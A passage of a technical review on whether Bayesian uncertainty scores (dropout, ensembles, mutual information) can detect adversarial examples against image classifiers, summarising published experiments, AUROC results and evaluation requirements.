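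Work from 2026 mostly supports the premise that attacks leave the data manifold, although it measures different things. *GeoDetect* (2026) examines CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors in a shared space. The vectors of attacked images have more of their energy in directions that clean images rarely use. This puts them off the manifold of CLIP's representations, which need not match the manifold of images. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) argues that ordinary attacks drift off the manifold into regions where they exploit artefacts of one particular model, and therefore often fail against other models. It proposes keeping the perturbation closer to the manifold, within the same size limit. If this is right, attacks could become harder to detect, because an attacker could avoid the perturbations on which models are most likely to disagree.

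### A Bayesian model without adversarial examples

Gal and Smith prove that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian neural network (a set of networks weighted by their posterior probability) cannot have adversarial examples. Their definition of an adversarial example is narrower than the usual one because the model must be confident about the original image and also confident, with a different label, about the perturbed one. They also count inputs far from the training data that get a confident prediction. With two classes, "confident" means that one label has a probability above $1-\tau$, and they suggest $\tau = 0.1$.

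The conditions are demanding:

- No training image has two conflicting labels. Gal and Smith say that this one can be relaxed.
- Every plausible network gives the right label of every training image a probability of exactly 1. It does the same for every transformed version of the image that keeps its true label, so the architecture must have all of these invariances built in.
- The averaged prediction changes continuously with the image. Each training image then has a small ball around it in which the prediction stays confident and correct.
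- Everywhere outside these balls, mutual information is above $H(\tau)$, the entropy of a prediction that gives one label a probability of $\tau$ and the other $1-\tau$. For $\tau = 0.1$ this is 0.325 nats.

The proof then has two cases. If the perturbed image is inside a ball, it keeps the label of the training image at the centre, so the attack has failed. If it is outside the balls, its predictive entropy is at least as large as its mutual information, which is above $H(\tau)$. With two classes, this means that neither label has a probability above $1-\tau$, so the model may misclassify the image, but not confidently.

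The last condition already contains most of the conclusion, because it requires high epistemic uncertainty everywhere away from the data. Gal and Smith acknowledge that theirs is not an existence proof and that some Bayesian models become uncertain too slowly as an image moves away from the training set. The theorem also doesn't guarantee high robust accuracy, only that an ideal model would have a reliable way to decline to answer. If an attack leads the model to give the wrong label a probability of 0.6, the classification is wrong, but the image isn't adversarial by the theorem's definition.

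The invariances matter because without them a model could avoid adversarial examples by rejecting everything it hasn't seen. In the spheres problem, a Bayesian network that treats all rotations of a point alike can classify every point correctly from one training point per sphere. Without this invariance, the same network would not be confidently wrong, but it would be uncertain about nearly every legitimate point. For photographs, nobody can list all the transformations that preserve the label. Gal and Smith argue that ordinary convolutional networks must capture enough of them, since these networks have low error and low uncertainty on test images. The argument is reasonable, but it falls well short of what the theorem requires.

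To see how a nearly ideal model behaves, they sampled networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a method that follows the posterior much more faithfully than dropout but is too slow for large datasets. On the artificial digits, mutual information was strongly correlated with the known density, and higher where the density was lower. They then ran an iterative attack on the HMC model and on an ordinary network, with random noise of the same maximum size as a control:

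| Maximum perturbation | HMC, attack | HMC, noise | Ordinary network, attack | Ordinary network, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 52% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 97% | 3% |

The percentages are the share of test images whose label changed. The attack did much better than noise against the ordinary network, but only slightly better against the HMC model. Two details make this contrast less impressive. Noise changed the HMC model's label far more often than the ordinary network's, so part of the small gap comes from instability under harmless changes. The attack also used a newly sampled network for each gradient, so one that averages the gradient over many samples, as Croce and Hein's did on random classifiers, might well do better.

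### Gaps in dropout uncertainty

MC dropout is a much cruder approximation. Smith and Gal visualised its failures by compressing MNIST to a two-dimensional latent space, again with a variational autoencoder. They decoded points from across this space into images, ran each image through a dropout network, and coloured a map of the space by the network's uncertainty.

Close to the training digits, the map matched the theory. Predictive entropy was high and mutual information was low on the borders between clusters of different digits, where the decoded images are ambiguous. Further out, mutual information was often high, but in some regions it was low and the network was confident even though the decoder produced nonsense. For example, the network classified a shapeless image as a 2.

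Mutual information was also low in large regions far from any training data, even though predictive entropy was high there. The dropout passes gave similar spread-out predictions, so the formula counted epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric, just as it does for a single network.

Smith and Gal attribute the holes to how dropout approximates the posterior. Training minimises a divergence that heavily penalises giving weight to networks the data make implausible, but only lightly penalises leaving out plausible ones. The approximation therefore tends to settle on one group of similar networks and miss others that would disagree with them. Smith and Gal suggest training several dropout networks from different starting weights and pooling all their passes. Judging by the map, even a small ensemble of this kind filled some of the holes.

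Gal and Smith measured the improvement in their other 2018 paper. On MNIST, an iterative attack with a maximum perturbation of 0.1 changed the label of 37% of images for a single dropout network and 26% for an ensemble of four. At 0.175, the figures were 91% and 79%. The ensemble helped but fell far short of the theorem's ideal model. Gal and Smith also used the holes to build an attack that needs no gradients. It searches the map for points that are far from the training data but have low mutual information, then decodes them. In a test with only 15 generated images, 76% received a probability above 0.9, compared with 60% for a gradient method.

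An ensemble isn't guaranteed to cover the posterior either. Smith and Gal point out that it would do so only if the posterior consisted of many separate groups of networks with about the same probability, and training arrived at each group about equally often.

Confident nonsense is not peculiar to small digit classifiers. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until an ordinary CIFAR-10 network gave a chosen class a probability above 0.9. They then measured how many directions the resulting images varied in, using the participation ratio

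$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the variances along the principal axes of the set of images. If all the variance is along one axis, $d$ is 1, and if it is equal along all of them, $d$ is the number of dimensions. Natural images of a class had a ratio of about 10. For the images that the network confidently assigned to a class, it was about 3,060 out of 3,072. Salvatore and colleagues propose this as the reason adversarial examples exist: if the region that counts as "cat" extends in nearly every direction, some part of it will be close to any image of a dog. In line with this, robust accuracy was higher in networks with a lower dimension, across the 18 they compared.

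The ratio measures how many directions the regions vary in, not their volume. Two classes can't both have a probability above 0.9, so the ten regions don't overlap and can't each fill most of the space. The search also started from noise that already varied in every direction, so the ratio would stay high if the search changed the noise only a little. But the result shows that a single network's confidence is a very poor guide to whether an image resembles the training data. It doesn't show whether separately trained networks would be confident about the *same* noise images, and mutual information depends on that.

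### Blends of two digits

We can most easily see whether mutual information tells unfamiliar images from ambiguous ones in an experiment where Smith and Gal blended pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. In pixel space, they averaged the two images, so the halfway point shows two faint digits on top of each other, which nobody would write. In latent space, they moved in a straight line from an autoencoder's code for one digit to its code for the other and decoded the points in between. The halfway point is usually a single digit that could be read as either one. They assume that the autoencoder captures the manifold reasonably well, so that the latent blends stay on it.

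Predictive entropy rose along both paths wherever the class became ambiguous. Mutual information stayed roughly flat along the latent path but peaked clearly along the pixel path. The same pattern appeared in a comparison of only the midpoints, using 3,000 random test digits of different classes. Mutual information had very different distributions for the two kinds of blend, while entropy could not separate them.

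For MNIST, this supports the premises that mutual information rises for unfamiliar images and that it does not rise for ambiguous ones. The second premise is riskier to generalise. Some handwritten digits look like a mix of two others, so the network was trained on shapes between a 4 and a 9. Ambiguous photographs are rarer, and the strong correlation between expected entropy and mutual information on ImageNet suggests that they often do raise mutual information.

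The pixel blends are also not attacks. They look odd, and nobody optimised them to fool a model. Their high mutual information means a detector would flag some harmless images just for being strange. An actual attack searches for a confident wrong prediction, and mutual information is always low where the averaged prediction is confident.

The theorem about ideal models uses the same limit in reverse. If mutual information stays high everywhere around an image, no attack can find a confident prediction there. An approximate model may wrongly give low mutual information to some of those inputs, and an attack can then find a confident prediction among them. Attacks on a dropout network therefore tend to find inputs where the uncertainty estimate has failed.

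An attack's effect on epistemic uncertainty can also depend on how far it moves the input. In *Exploiting epistemic uncertainty of the deep learning models to generate adversarial samples*, Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021) argue from an MNIST example that dropout uncertainty can peak beyond the decision boundary rather than on it.

### Do plausible models share the weakness?

The argument so far assumes that an attacked image is unfamiliar to the model. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) give a reason to doubt this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With labels $y$ of $+1$ and $-1$, a feature is useful if it is positively correlated with the label, meaning $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0$. It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive even after an attacker applies the worst allowed perturbation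 to every image. They claim that ordinary datasets contain many features that are useful but not robust. Training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using these features, and an attack works by reversing their correlation with the label.

In their main experiment, they took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a target class, and perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the image with the target class. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats and ships as frogs. They trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on normal images with correct labels. It reached 63.3% accuracy when the target classes were random, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing.

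A stricter version of the experiment rules out the possibility that the network learned from faint traces of visible shape. The target depended on the original class, so that, for example, every dog became a cat. Anything the network learned from the visible shapes would lead it to the wrong answer, yet it still scored 43.7% on the test. The perturbations must therefore have contained real information about the target class.

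This weakens the detection argument even if attacked images do lie off the manifold. A dog with the invisible features of a cat may never occur naturally, but the models have seen those cat features many times and have learned, correctly, that they predict "cat". A Bayesian model would be unsure only if some of its plausible networks gave more weight to the visible dog. If they all rely on the same non-robust features, they will agree on the wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues found evidence that five architectures share such features. Attacks on the original network more often fooled the architectures that learned more from the relabelled images.

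Goodfellow and colleagues' near-linearity explanation raises a similar worry. Suppose that the plausible models are all linear with $n$ inputs, that their average weights have a mean magnitude of $m$, and that each model's weights deviate independently from the average with standard deviation $s$. An attack along the signs of the average weights shifts the average score by $\epsilon m n$, as for a single linear model, but the models' shifts differ by only about $\epsilon s \sqrt{n}$. For a CIFAR-10 image, even if $s = m$, the average shift is about 55 times this difference. Real networks are only partly linear and their deviations aren't independent, but the calculation shows how an attack can move all the models together.

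Other explanations fit better with the uncertainty argument. In 2016 Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin constructed linear classifiers that are not vulnerable to adversarial examples, which counts against linearity as a full explanation. They proposed that the decision boundary lies close to the data because it is strongly tilted relative to the line between the class averages, so a small step can cross it and change the label. If the tilt is along directions in which natural images hardly vary, the data do little to determine it. Separately trained networks might then have differently tilted boundaries, and an attack on one would cause them to disagree. Smith and Gal regard many of the rival explanations as compatible with the manifold hypothesis.

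Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. Normal images activate only a few features, so this interference is small. An attacker can slightly activate many features so that the interference adds up on a chosen target. In toy models that represented 100 features with 20 hidden units, more superposition generally made the model more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For ResNet18, a standard image classifier, the evidence was only indirect, because nobody can yet control superposition in a real network. On this account, an attacked input activates far more features than usual. Whether the members of an ensemble would disagree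 about that input depends on whether their features overlap in the same way.

These explanations can all be partly right. Ilyas and colleagues concede that adversarial examples may have other causes. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that do not transfer to other models and from which a new network cannot learn the target class. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these blind spots of one set of weights adversarial bugs, and separates them from attacks that use non-robust features. Mutual information should be much better at catching bugs than at catching those attacks, because other plausible models don't share the bugs. The mix probably also depends on the attacker. An attack on a single network can exploit that network's own blind spots, but an attack on the averaged prediction of an ensemble has to find perturbations that fool most of its members.

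## Detecting adversarial inputs with uncertainty scores

To build a simple uncertainty detector, an engineer picks a score, such as mutual information over several dropout passes, and computes it for clean images that the network did not train on. The engineer then sets a threshold that only a chosen share of these images exceed. If a new image scores above the threshold, the system declines to answer. Otherwise, it returns the network's label.

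With 1,000 clean images and a target false positive rate of 5%, the threshold lies just below the 50th highest score. Because of sampling error, the true rate could easily be between about 3.6% and 6.4%. Setting the threshold requires no attacked images, so the detector isn't specific to any known attack. But the detector only works if attacks raise the score, and some attacks lower it.

### Dropout variance and feature density

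Feinman and colleagues built one of the first detectors of this kind in 2017. Their uncertainty score was the variance of the class probabilities over 50 dropout passes. They combined it with an estimate of how densely the training images of the predicted class surround the new image:

$$\hat K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $t$ is the network's predicted label, $X_t$ is the set of training images with that label, and $\phi$ gives the activations of the last hidden layer. The bandwidth $\sigma$ controls how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance. An image has low density if its features are unlike those of the training images in its predicted class.

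The two scores should catch different attacks. Density should flag an attacked image that is still far from the wrong class, while dropout variance should help when the image is close to both the wrong class and the decision boundary. Feinman and colleagues acknowledge that an image near the wrong class but well away from the boundary is a hard case for both scores.

They attacked only test images that the network had classified correctly, and compared each attacked image with its original:

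| Attack | MNIST: variance rose | MNIST: density fell | CIFAR-10: variance rose | CIFAR-10: density fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 92.2% | 95.6% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Iterative, stops when the label changes | 99.2% | 98.0% | 83.4% | 76.4% |
| Iterative, continues past that point | 60.7% | 90.5% | 4.0% | 98.8% |
| Saliency map | 98.7% | 98.5% | 93.5% | 91.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 98.5% | 98.4% | 92.9% | 92.4% |

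The iterative attack is the basic iterative method, which repeats the same kind of step as PGD but starts from the original image instead of a random point. The saliency map attack changes a few pixels by a large amount. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a small perturbation that makes the model score the wrong label higher than the right one.

Feinman and colleagues conclude that attacks generally raise uncertainty, which is true of four of the five rows. The exception is one of the two iterative rows, which use the same attack on the same network and differ only in when the attack stops. On CIFAR-10, variance rose for 83.4% of images when the attack stopped at the first wrong label, but for only 4.0% when it continued. Past the decision boundary, the network becomes confident in the wrong label, and the dropout passes agree again.

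To detect attacks, they fed both scores into a logistic regression, a simple classifier that weights and adds its inputs. The negative examples were clean images and images with random noise of about the same size as the attack. Over all attacks, the combined AUROC was 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

These figures are weak evidence that uncertainty can detect attacks. The best result on CIFAR-10, an AUROC of 0.954, was for the attack that continued past the boundary, even though that attack almost never raised the variance. Density must have accounted for most of this result, unless the regression learned to treat low variance as a sign of attack. Feinman and colleagues show curves for each score alone but give AUROC values only for the combination. The regression also learned its weights from images that the same attacks had produced,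 so their description of the method as oblivious to the attack algorithm is true only of a threshold on one score.

### The cats-and-dogs test

Smith and Gal compared the scores separately in 2018, on photographs of cats and dogs. They replaced the final layer of a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet with a dropout layer and a new output layer, and computed uncertainty from 20 dropout passes. The negatives were random test images and test images with Gaussian noise. The positives were images altered by one of three attacks: a single-step attack, the basic iterative method, and a version of it with momentum, which carries over part of each step's direction into the next. The attacks could change any pixel value by at most 5 or 10, depending on the limit used.

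The table gives the AUROC of each score. For the dropout network's entropy, it also gives the AUROC if low entropy were treated as the sign of an attack, which is one minus the reported figure.

| Attack and limit | Attack success, dropout network | Entropy, ordinary network | Entropy, dropout network | Same, reversed | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative, 5 | 90.0% | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
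| Momentum, 5 | 91.7% | 0.347 | 0.048 | 0.952 | 0.657 |
| Single-step, 5 | 56.3% | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.574 | 0.557 |
| Iterative, 10 | 91.7% | 0.302 | 0.069 | 0.931 | 0.708 |
| Momentum, 10 | 90.7% | 0.350 | 0.053 | 0.947 | 0.661 |
| Single-step, 10 | 54.7% | 0.502 | 0.480 | 0.520 | 0.529 |

Smith and Gal conclude that only mutual information is useful for detecting these attacks. If high uncertainty has to be the warning sign, this is correct. But an AUROC of 0.071 is much further from chance than 0.728, so entropy separates attacked images from the others far better. It just does so in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts. Reversed, the dropout network's entropy beats mutual information in five of the six rows. Even the ordinary network's entropy, which takes a single pass, would reach 0.678 for the iterative attack at limit 5. For the other iterative and momentum attacks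 it would come within about 0.01 of mutual information. (Smith and Gal attacked the two networks separately, so the images are not identical.)

Reversing the score is not a practical fix, however. An engineer who sets a threshold on clean images can't tell from them whether to reject high or low scores. The reversed detector would also reject the clearest photographs of cats and dogs, which are the ones the network classifies best. And an attacker could evade it by stopping at the decision boundary, which should leave entropy high. Feinman and colleagues' iterative attack reversed the usual effect on dropout variance just by continuing past that boundary.

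Smith and Gal suggest that entropy did badly because many of the clean photographs are ambiguous to the network. The set-up may have exaggerated this, because the noisy images among the negatives could also have high entropy, and because dropout made the network less accurate, which probably spread out its predictions on clean images. Smith and Gal attribute the lower accuracy to a dropout rate that may have been too high. Attacks succeeded more often against the dropout network than against the ordinary one (90.0% against 75.7% for the iterative attack at limit 5), although Smith and Gal conclude that dropout networks are harder to attack.

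Mutual information is predictive entropy minus expected entropy, so if attacked images tend to have lower predictive entropy but higher mutual information, their expected entropy must usually have fallen even further. For example, suppose all 20 passes give a clean image class probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Its predictive entropy is 0.50 nats and its mutual information is zero. If 18 passes give an attacked image probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the other two give it 0.5 and 0.5, its predictive entropy is only 0.22 nats but its mutual information is 0.10 nats. The strong correlation between epistemic and aleatoric estimates on natural test images therefore need not hold under attack, which is the best argument for computing the two separately.

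Even so, the epistemic score was a weak detector. Its AUROC of 0.728 would mean catching about 22% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate, if the scores of attacked and other images were normally distributed with equal spread. One reason may be that dropout was applied only in the new final layers, so every pass received identical features from the rest of the ResNet. If an attack turns a cat's features into a dog's, the passes can differ only in how the final layers interpret those features.

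Mutual information was barely better than chance at detecting the single-step attack. Smith and Gal suspect that this is related to the attack's low success rate. Dilution by failed attacks can't fully explain the result, because the AUROC at limit 5 fell from 0.557 to 0.497 when they removed the images whose label had not changed.

### Adding closeness to the training data

Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021), in *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tried to cover the attacks that leave the network confident. They split the variance of each class's prediction into two parts:

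$$\bar p_c(1-\bar p_c) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p^{(m)}_c\big(1-p^{(m)}_c\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \big(p^{(m)}_c-\bar p_c\big)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The epistemic part, averaged over the classes, is the dropout variance. Two further scores are predictive entropy and the ratio of the epistemic part to the aleatoric part, called scibilic uncertainty. All the scores came from 50 dropout passes.

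The fifth score, closeness, requires a second network. Its inputs are the first network's last hidden activations for three versions of each training image: clean, noisy, and perturbed by the basic iterative method. It learns to assign all three to the image's original class. For a new image, the score is the probability that the second network gives to the first network's label. If an attack makes the first network classify a dog as a cat but the second network still classifies it as a dog, the score is near zero. Closeness therefore measures agreement with a second classifier trained on attacks more than distance from the training data.

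The AUROC values below come from some of their experiments. As in the work of Feinman and colleagues, a logistic regression combined the scores, and the negatives included noisy images.

| Data and limit | Attack | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Entropy | Closeness | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.12 | Iterative | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| MNIST, 0.30 | Iterative | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
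| CIFAR-10, 0.02 | Iterative | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.04 | Iterative | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.04 | DeepFool | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.04 | Carlini-Wagner | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

The MNIST rows fit Tuna and colleagues' explanation. A moderate perturbation leaves the image near the decision boundary, where all the uncertainty scores are high. A large one makes the network confident in the wrong label, and only closeness still works well. DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary and stops once the label changes, shows the reverse pattern on CIFAR-10. The network is uncertain about DeepFool's images, but closeness is the weakest score.

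The result for the iterative attack on CIFAR-10 is harder to explain. At the larger limit, about 10/255, entropy reaches an AUROC of 0.95, whereas Feinman and colleagues found that this type of attack almost always failed to raise dropout variance on CIFAR-10. The two networks differ, but the way the AUROCs were calculated may be a simpler explanation. A logistic regression can learn to treat either high or low uncertainty as evidence of an attack, and Tuna and colleagues don't make clear whether the figures for single scores also come from such a fit. If they do, some of the high values may mean that attacked images had *less* uncertainty. Results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, suggest that the signs are inconsistent. The scibilic score has an AUROC of 0.33 for the iterative attack and 0.69 for PGD at the same limit, although the two attacks are nearly identical. Reversing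 the sign of the score for the iterative attack would change its AUROC to 0.67.

In these results, the epistemic part outperforms the aleatoric part only slightly more often than the reverse. Across three datasets, five attacks and two limits each, its AUROC is higher in 16 of 30 cases, lower in 13 and equal in one. Christensen and colleagues call uncertainty estimates entangled when the aleatoric score is better than the epistemic one at detecting unfamiliar inputs. If we apply their criterion to attacks, Tuna and colleagues' estimates are entangled in those 13 cases. The epistemic part is more clearly useful for the Carlini-Wagner attack, where its AUROC is higher in all six cases.

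### Moving uncertain images back

Images just past the decision boundary are also the easiest to correct. In *Uncertainty as a Swiss army knife*, Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2022) proposed a defence against attacks such as DeepFool. It corrects images rather than rejecting them, by perturbing each input before classification to lower its epistemic uncertainty. They report a worst-case success rate of about 95% without a loss of clean accuracy.

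An image near the boundary can become less uncertain by moving to the correct side or by moving deeper into the wrong class. To avoid the latter, the system also computes the gradient of the loss for the label that the network currently predicts, and discards the part of the uncertainty gradient that overlaps with it. On Fashion-MNIST, this lowered DeepFool's success rate after the correction from 9.98% to 0.03%.

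A later version, *TENET* (2023), came with tests on a wider range of attacks. Tuna and co-authors reported these success rates against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, with the correction following the epistemic score:

| Attack | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 76.23% | 1.21% |
| Carlini-Wagner, lowest confidence | 78.26% | 5.50% |
| Carlini-Wagner, higher confidence | 74.39% | 73.44% |
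| PGD | 76.36% | 75.98% |

The correction nearly eliminates attacks that stop at the boundary but does almost nothing against the others, because it can move each pixel value by only about 0.2/255, compared with 4/255 for the PGD attack. The images it corrects must therefore have been extremely close to the boundary. An attacker can defeat it by raising the confidence setting of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Clean accuracy also fell slightly in these tests, from 79.38% to 77.84%, with a variant of the correction that follows the scibilic score.

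*TENET* adds defensive distillation, a training method that makes a network's predictions very confident and its loss gradients close to zero. PGD then succeeds on only 4.58% of images, with or without the correction. This is weak evidence of robustness, because Croce and Hein showed that vanishing gradients can make PGD fail even when adversarial examples exist. The paper also tests an adaptive attack that works around two other components, a median filter and a reduction in colour depth. The attack's low success rates do not establish robustness either, since Tuna and co-authors attribute them to the vanishing gradients as well.

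### Results from 2025 and 2026

A study of video gives some support to the expectation that attacks raise epistemic uncertainty. *Bayesian selective scan for robust long-horizon action recognition via reliability-aware discretization* (2026) describes a model that recognises actions in video and computes both kinds of uncertainty. Sensor-like noise raised aleatoric uncertainty and adversarial perturbations raised epistemic uncertainty, as Smith and Gal hoped. However, the attacks were mainly single-step and PGD attacks, and the paper acknowledges that an attacker who targets the uncertainty estimate might weaken the gains.

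*AEGIS* (2026), a detector for vision sensors, also uses a score that it calls epistemic. Its final stage is an evidential network that uses five features to sort inputs into six classes. The score is $u = K/S$, where $K$ is the number of classes and $S$ is the total concentration of the Dirichlet distribution. With no evidence, $u$ is 1. With 54 units of evidence, $S$ is 60 and $u$ is 0.1, whichever classes the evidence supports. The score measures how little evidence the detector has for its own classification, not how much plausible image classifiers disagree. If the six classes include attacks from training, a familiar attack should give strong evidence for its class and therefore a low uncertainty score. The predicted class would then identify known attacks, and the uncertainty score would be useful mainly for new ones.

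Both papers use an epistemic score. Sournac and colleagues (2026) test a standard adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, but a single network allows them to measure only total uncertainty. Under a 100-step PGD attack, they report an AUROC of 0.777 for distinguishing wrong predictions from correct ones among attacked images, which is a different task from detecting the attack.

Much of the recent evidence for mutual information comes from tests on unfamiliar inputs rather than adversarial ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) finds that it is the best of three epistemic scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs. With dropout, its AUROC was 0.809 for images from Places365, a collection of scene photographs, and 0.969 for images of house numbers. These results don't carry over to attacks, because the images were not optimised to make a network confident. They may not carry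 over to other kinds of image either. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), which used a dataset of MRI quality ratings, the epistemic score from dropout had an AUROC of 0.543 or 0.409 for images from other datasets, depending on the dropout rate, while an ensemble reached 0.750. If a dropout score can't detect unfamiliar images that were not designed to evade detection, it is a poor basis for detecting attacks.

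Ensembles also have a limitation against confident attacks. Christensen and colleagues' work on impossible combinations implies that, when every model is nearly certain, mutual information can take only a few values. With five models and two classes, it is about 0 if they all agree, 0.50 if one disagrees and 0.67 if two do. Moving the threshold between 0 and 0.50 then makes almost no difference. The detector in effect flags an input when at least one model disagrees, so it misses attacks that make all five confidently predict the same wrong class.

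This gives a reason to train ensemble members that make different mistakes. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* (2024) trains such ensembles on heart recordings. One of its decorrelated ensembles most consistently had the largest gap in uncertainty between wrong and right predictions under attack. This suggests that such ensembles could help detect attacks, but the comparison doesn't measure how well they separate attacked recordings from clean ones.

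### What a detection claim must report

The AUROC values above for dropout scores all come from attacks that did not try to keep the score low. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) used an attack that took the dropout detector into account and evaded it in 98% of cases on MNIST. They evaded all ten detectors they examined, so the problem is not specific to uncertainty.

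A detection claim must therefore state what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner distinguish an attacker who is unaware of the detector, one who knows its type and training method but not its parameters, and one who knows everything. One of the ten methods trained the classifier to assign adversarial examples to an extra class. It detected 98.5% of attacks on MNIST when the attacker was unaware of it, but none when the attacker had full knowledge. To evade it, the attacker had to increase the average perturbation by only about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26 in $\ell_2$ distance.

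The attack itself needs more description than a name and a perturbation limit, because the point at which it stops can reverse the effect on uncertainty. Carlini and Wagner's standard attack makes this choice explicit. For a target label $t$, it minimises

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + c\,\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$ and $c$ balances the two terms. Once the target's score leads all the others by $\kappa$, a larger lead no longer lowers the second term. With $\kappa = 0$, the image is only just misclassified, and a higher $\kappa$ gives a more confident error. A detector that researchers have tested only at $\kappa = 0$ has faced only the attacks that are easiest for an uncertainty score to catch. Results should therefore cover a range of $\kappa$, or of stopping points for iterative attacks.

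A paper should also state which score its detector used, whether that score measured epistemic or total uncertainty, and whether high or low values counted as suspicious. If the direction or the weights came from a regression, the test needs at least one attack that was not in the regression's training data. Otherwise the result shows how well the detector recognises familiar attacks, and the uncertainty score may have contributed little. AUROC values for each score alone would show whether that happened.

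AUROC alone does not show how well a detector would work in practice. Carlini and Wagner found that, against an unaware attacker on CIFAR-10, two of the ten detectors needed a false positive rate of 40% to catch 70% of attacks. Readers need the detection and false positive rates at a threshold that someone could plausibly use, along with the kinds of images used as negatives. The negatives should include natural errors, because a detector that merely flags difficult images may do well when the negatives are easy. How many alarms are false in practice also depends on how common attacks are.

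An evaluation should also account for the attack's success rate, because accepting an attacked image does no harm if the attack failed. The most useful single figure is therefore the share of attacked images that the network misclassifies and the detector accepts. If an attack changes the label of 90% of images and the detector catches 22% of those, this share is about 70%. Researchers should report it for more than one dataset, since Carlini and Wagner found that some defences that helped slightly on MNIST failed on CIFAR-10.

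An attacker may also want the detector to raise an alarm. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) points out that pushing uncertainty up can make a system unavailable, because the system rejects inputs it would have classified correctly. If each rejection sends an image to a human reviewer, enough of these images could occupy all the reviewers. Counting only missed attacks would not reveal this weakness, so a test should also measure how many correctly classified images an attacker can push over the rejection threshold.

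## Whether uncertainty tells attacks from natural errors

Most of the detectors in the previous section had to separate attacked images from clean or noisy ones. In use, a detector also receives unattacked images that the network gets wrong, and these can have high uncertainty too. An operator who sees a high score would want to know whether it comes from an attack or an ordinary mistake.

### Four kinds of input

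Suppose the theory is right in every respect: only ambiguous images have high expected entropy, only unfamiliar images have high mutual information, and attacks make an image unfamiliar. The scores should then look like this:

| Input | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, classified correctly | Low | Low | Low |
| Ambiguous, misclassified | High | High | Low |
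| Unfamiliar, misclassified | High | Low to medium | High |
| Attacked | High | Low to medium | High |

The last two rows are identical. Even in the best case, the scores would separate attacks from ambiguous images but not from unfamiliar ones.

Some uncertain images don't fit the table. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) looked at the 300 MNIST test images to which an ordinary classifier gave the highest predictive entropy, and considered only 18 potentially ambiguous. Some of the others were not valid digits, and some were clear digits that the classifier wasn't confident about.

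### Measured scores

The same study comes closest to testing the table. Weiss and colleagues generated ambiguous images with an autoencoder, and included some in the training data so that ambiguous test images would not also be unfamiliar. Their other test sets contained attacked images, corrupted images and invalid ones (clothing shown to a digit classifier, and digits shown to a clothing classifier). The AUROC values below compare each set with ordinary test images, averaged over four network architectures:

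| Data | Score | Ambiguous | Attacked | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Predictive entropy, dropout | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| MNIST | Mutual information, dropout | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MNIST | Mutual information, ensemble | 0.84 | – | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| MNIST | Mahalanobis distance | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Predictive entropy, dropout | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
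| Fashion-MNIST | Mutual information, dropout | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Mutual information, ensemble | 0.57 | – | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Mahalanobis distance | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

There are no ensemble results for attacks because the attacks targeted single networks. The study doesn't report expected entropy.

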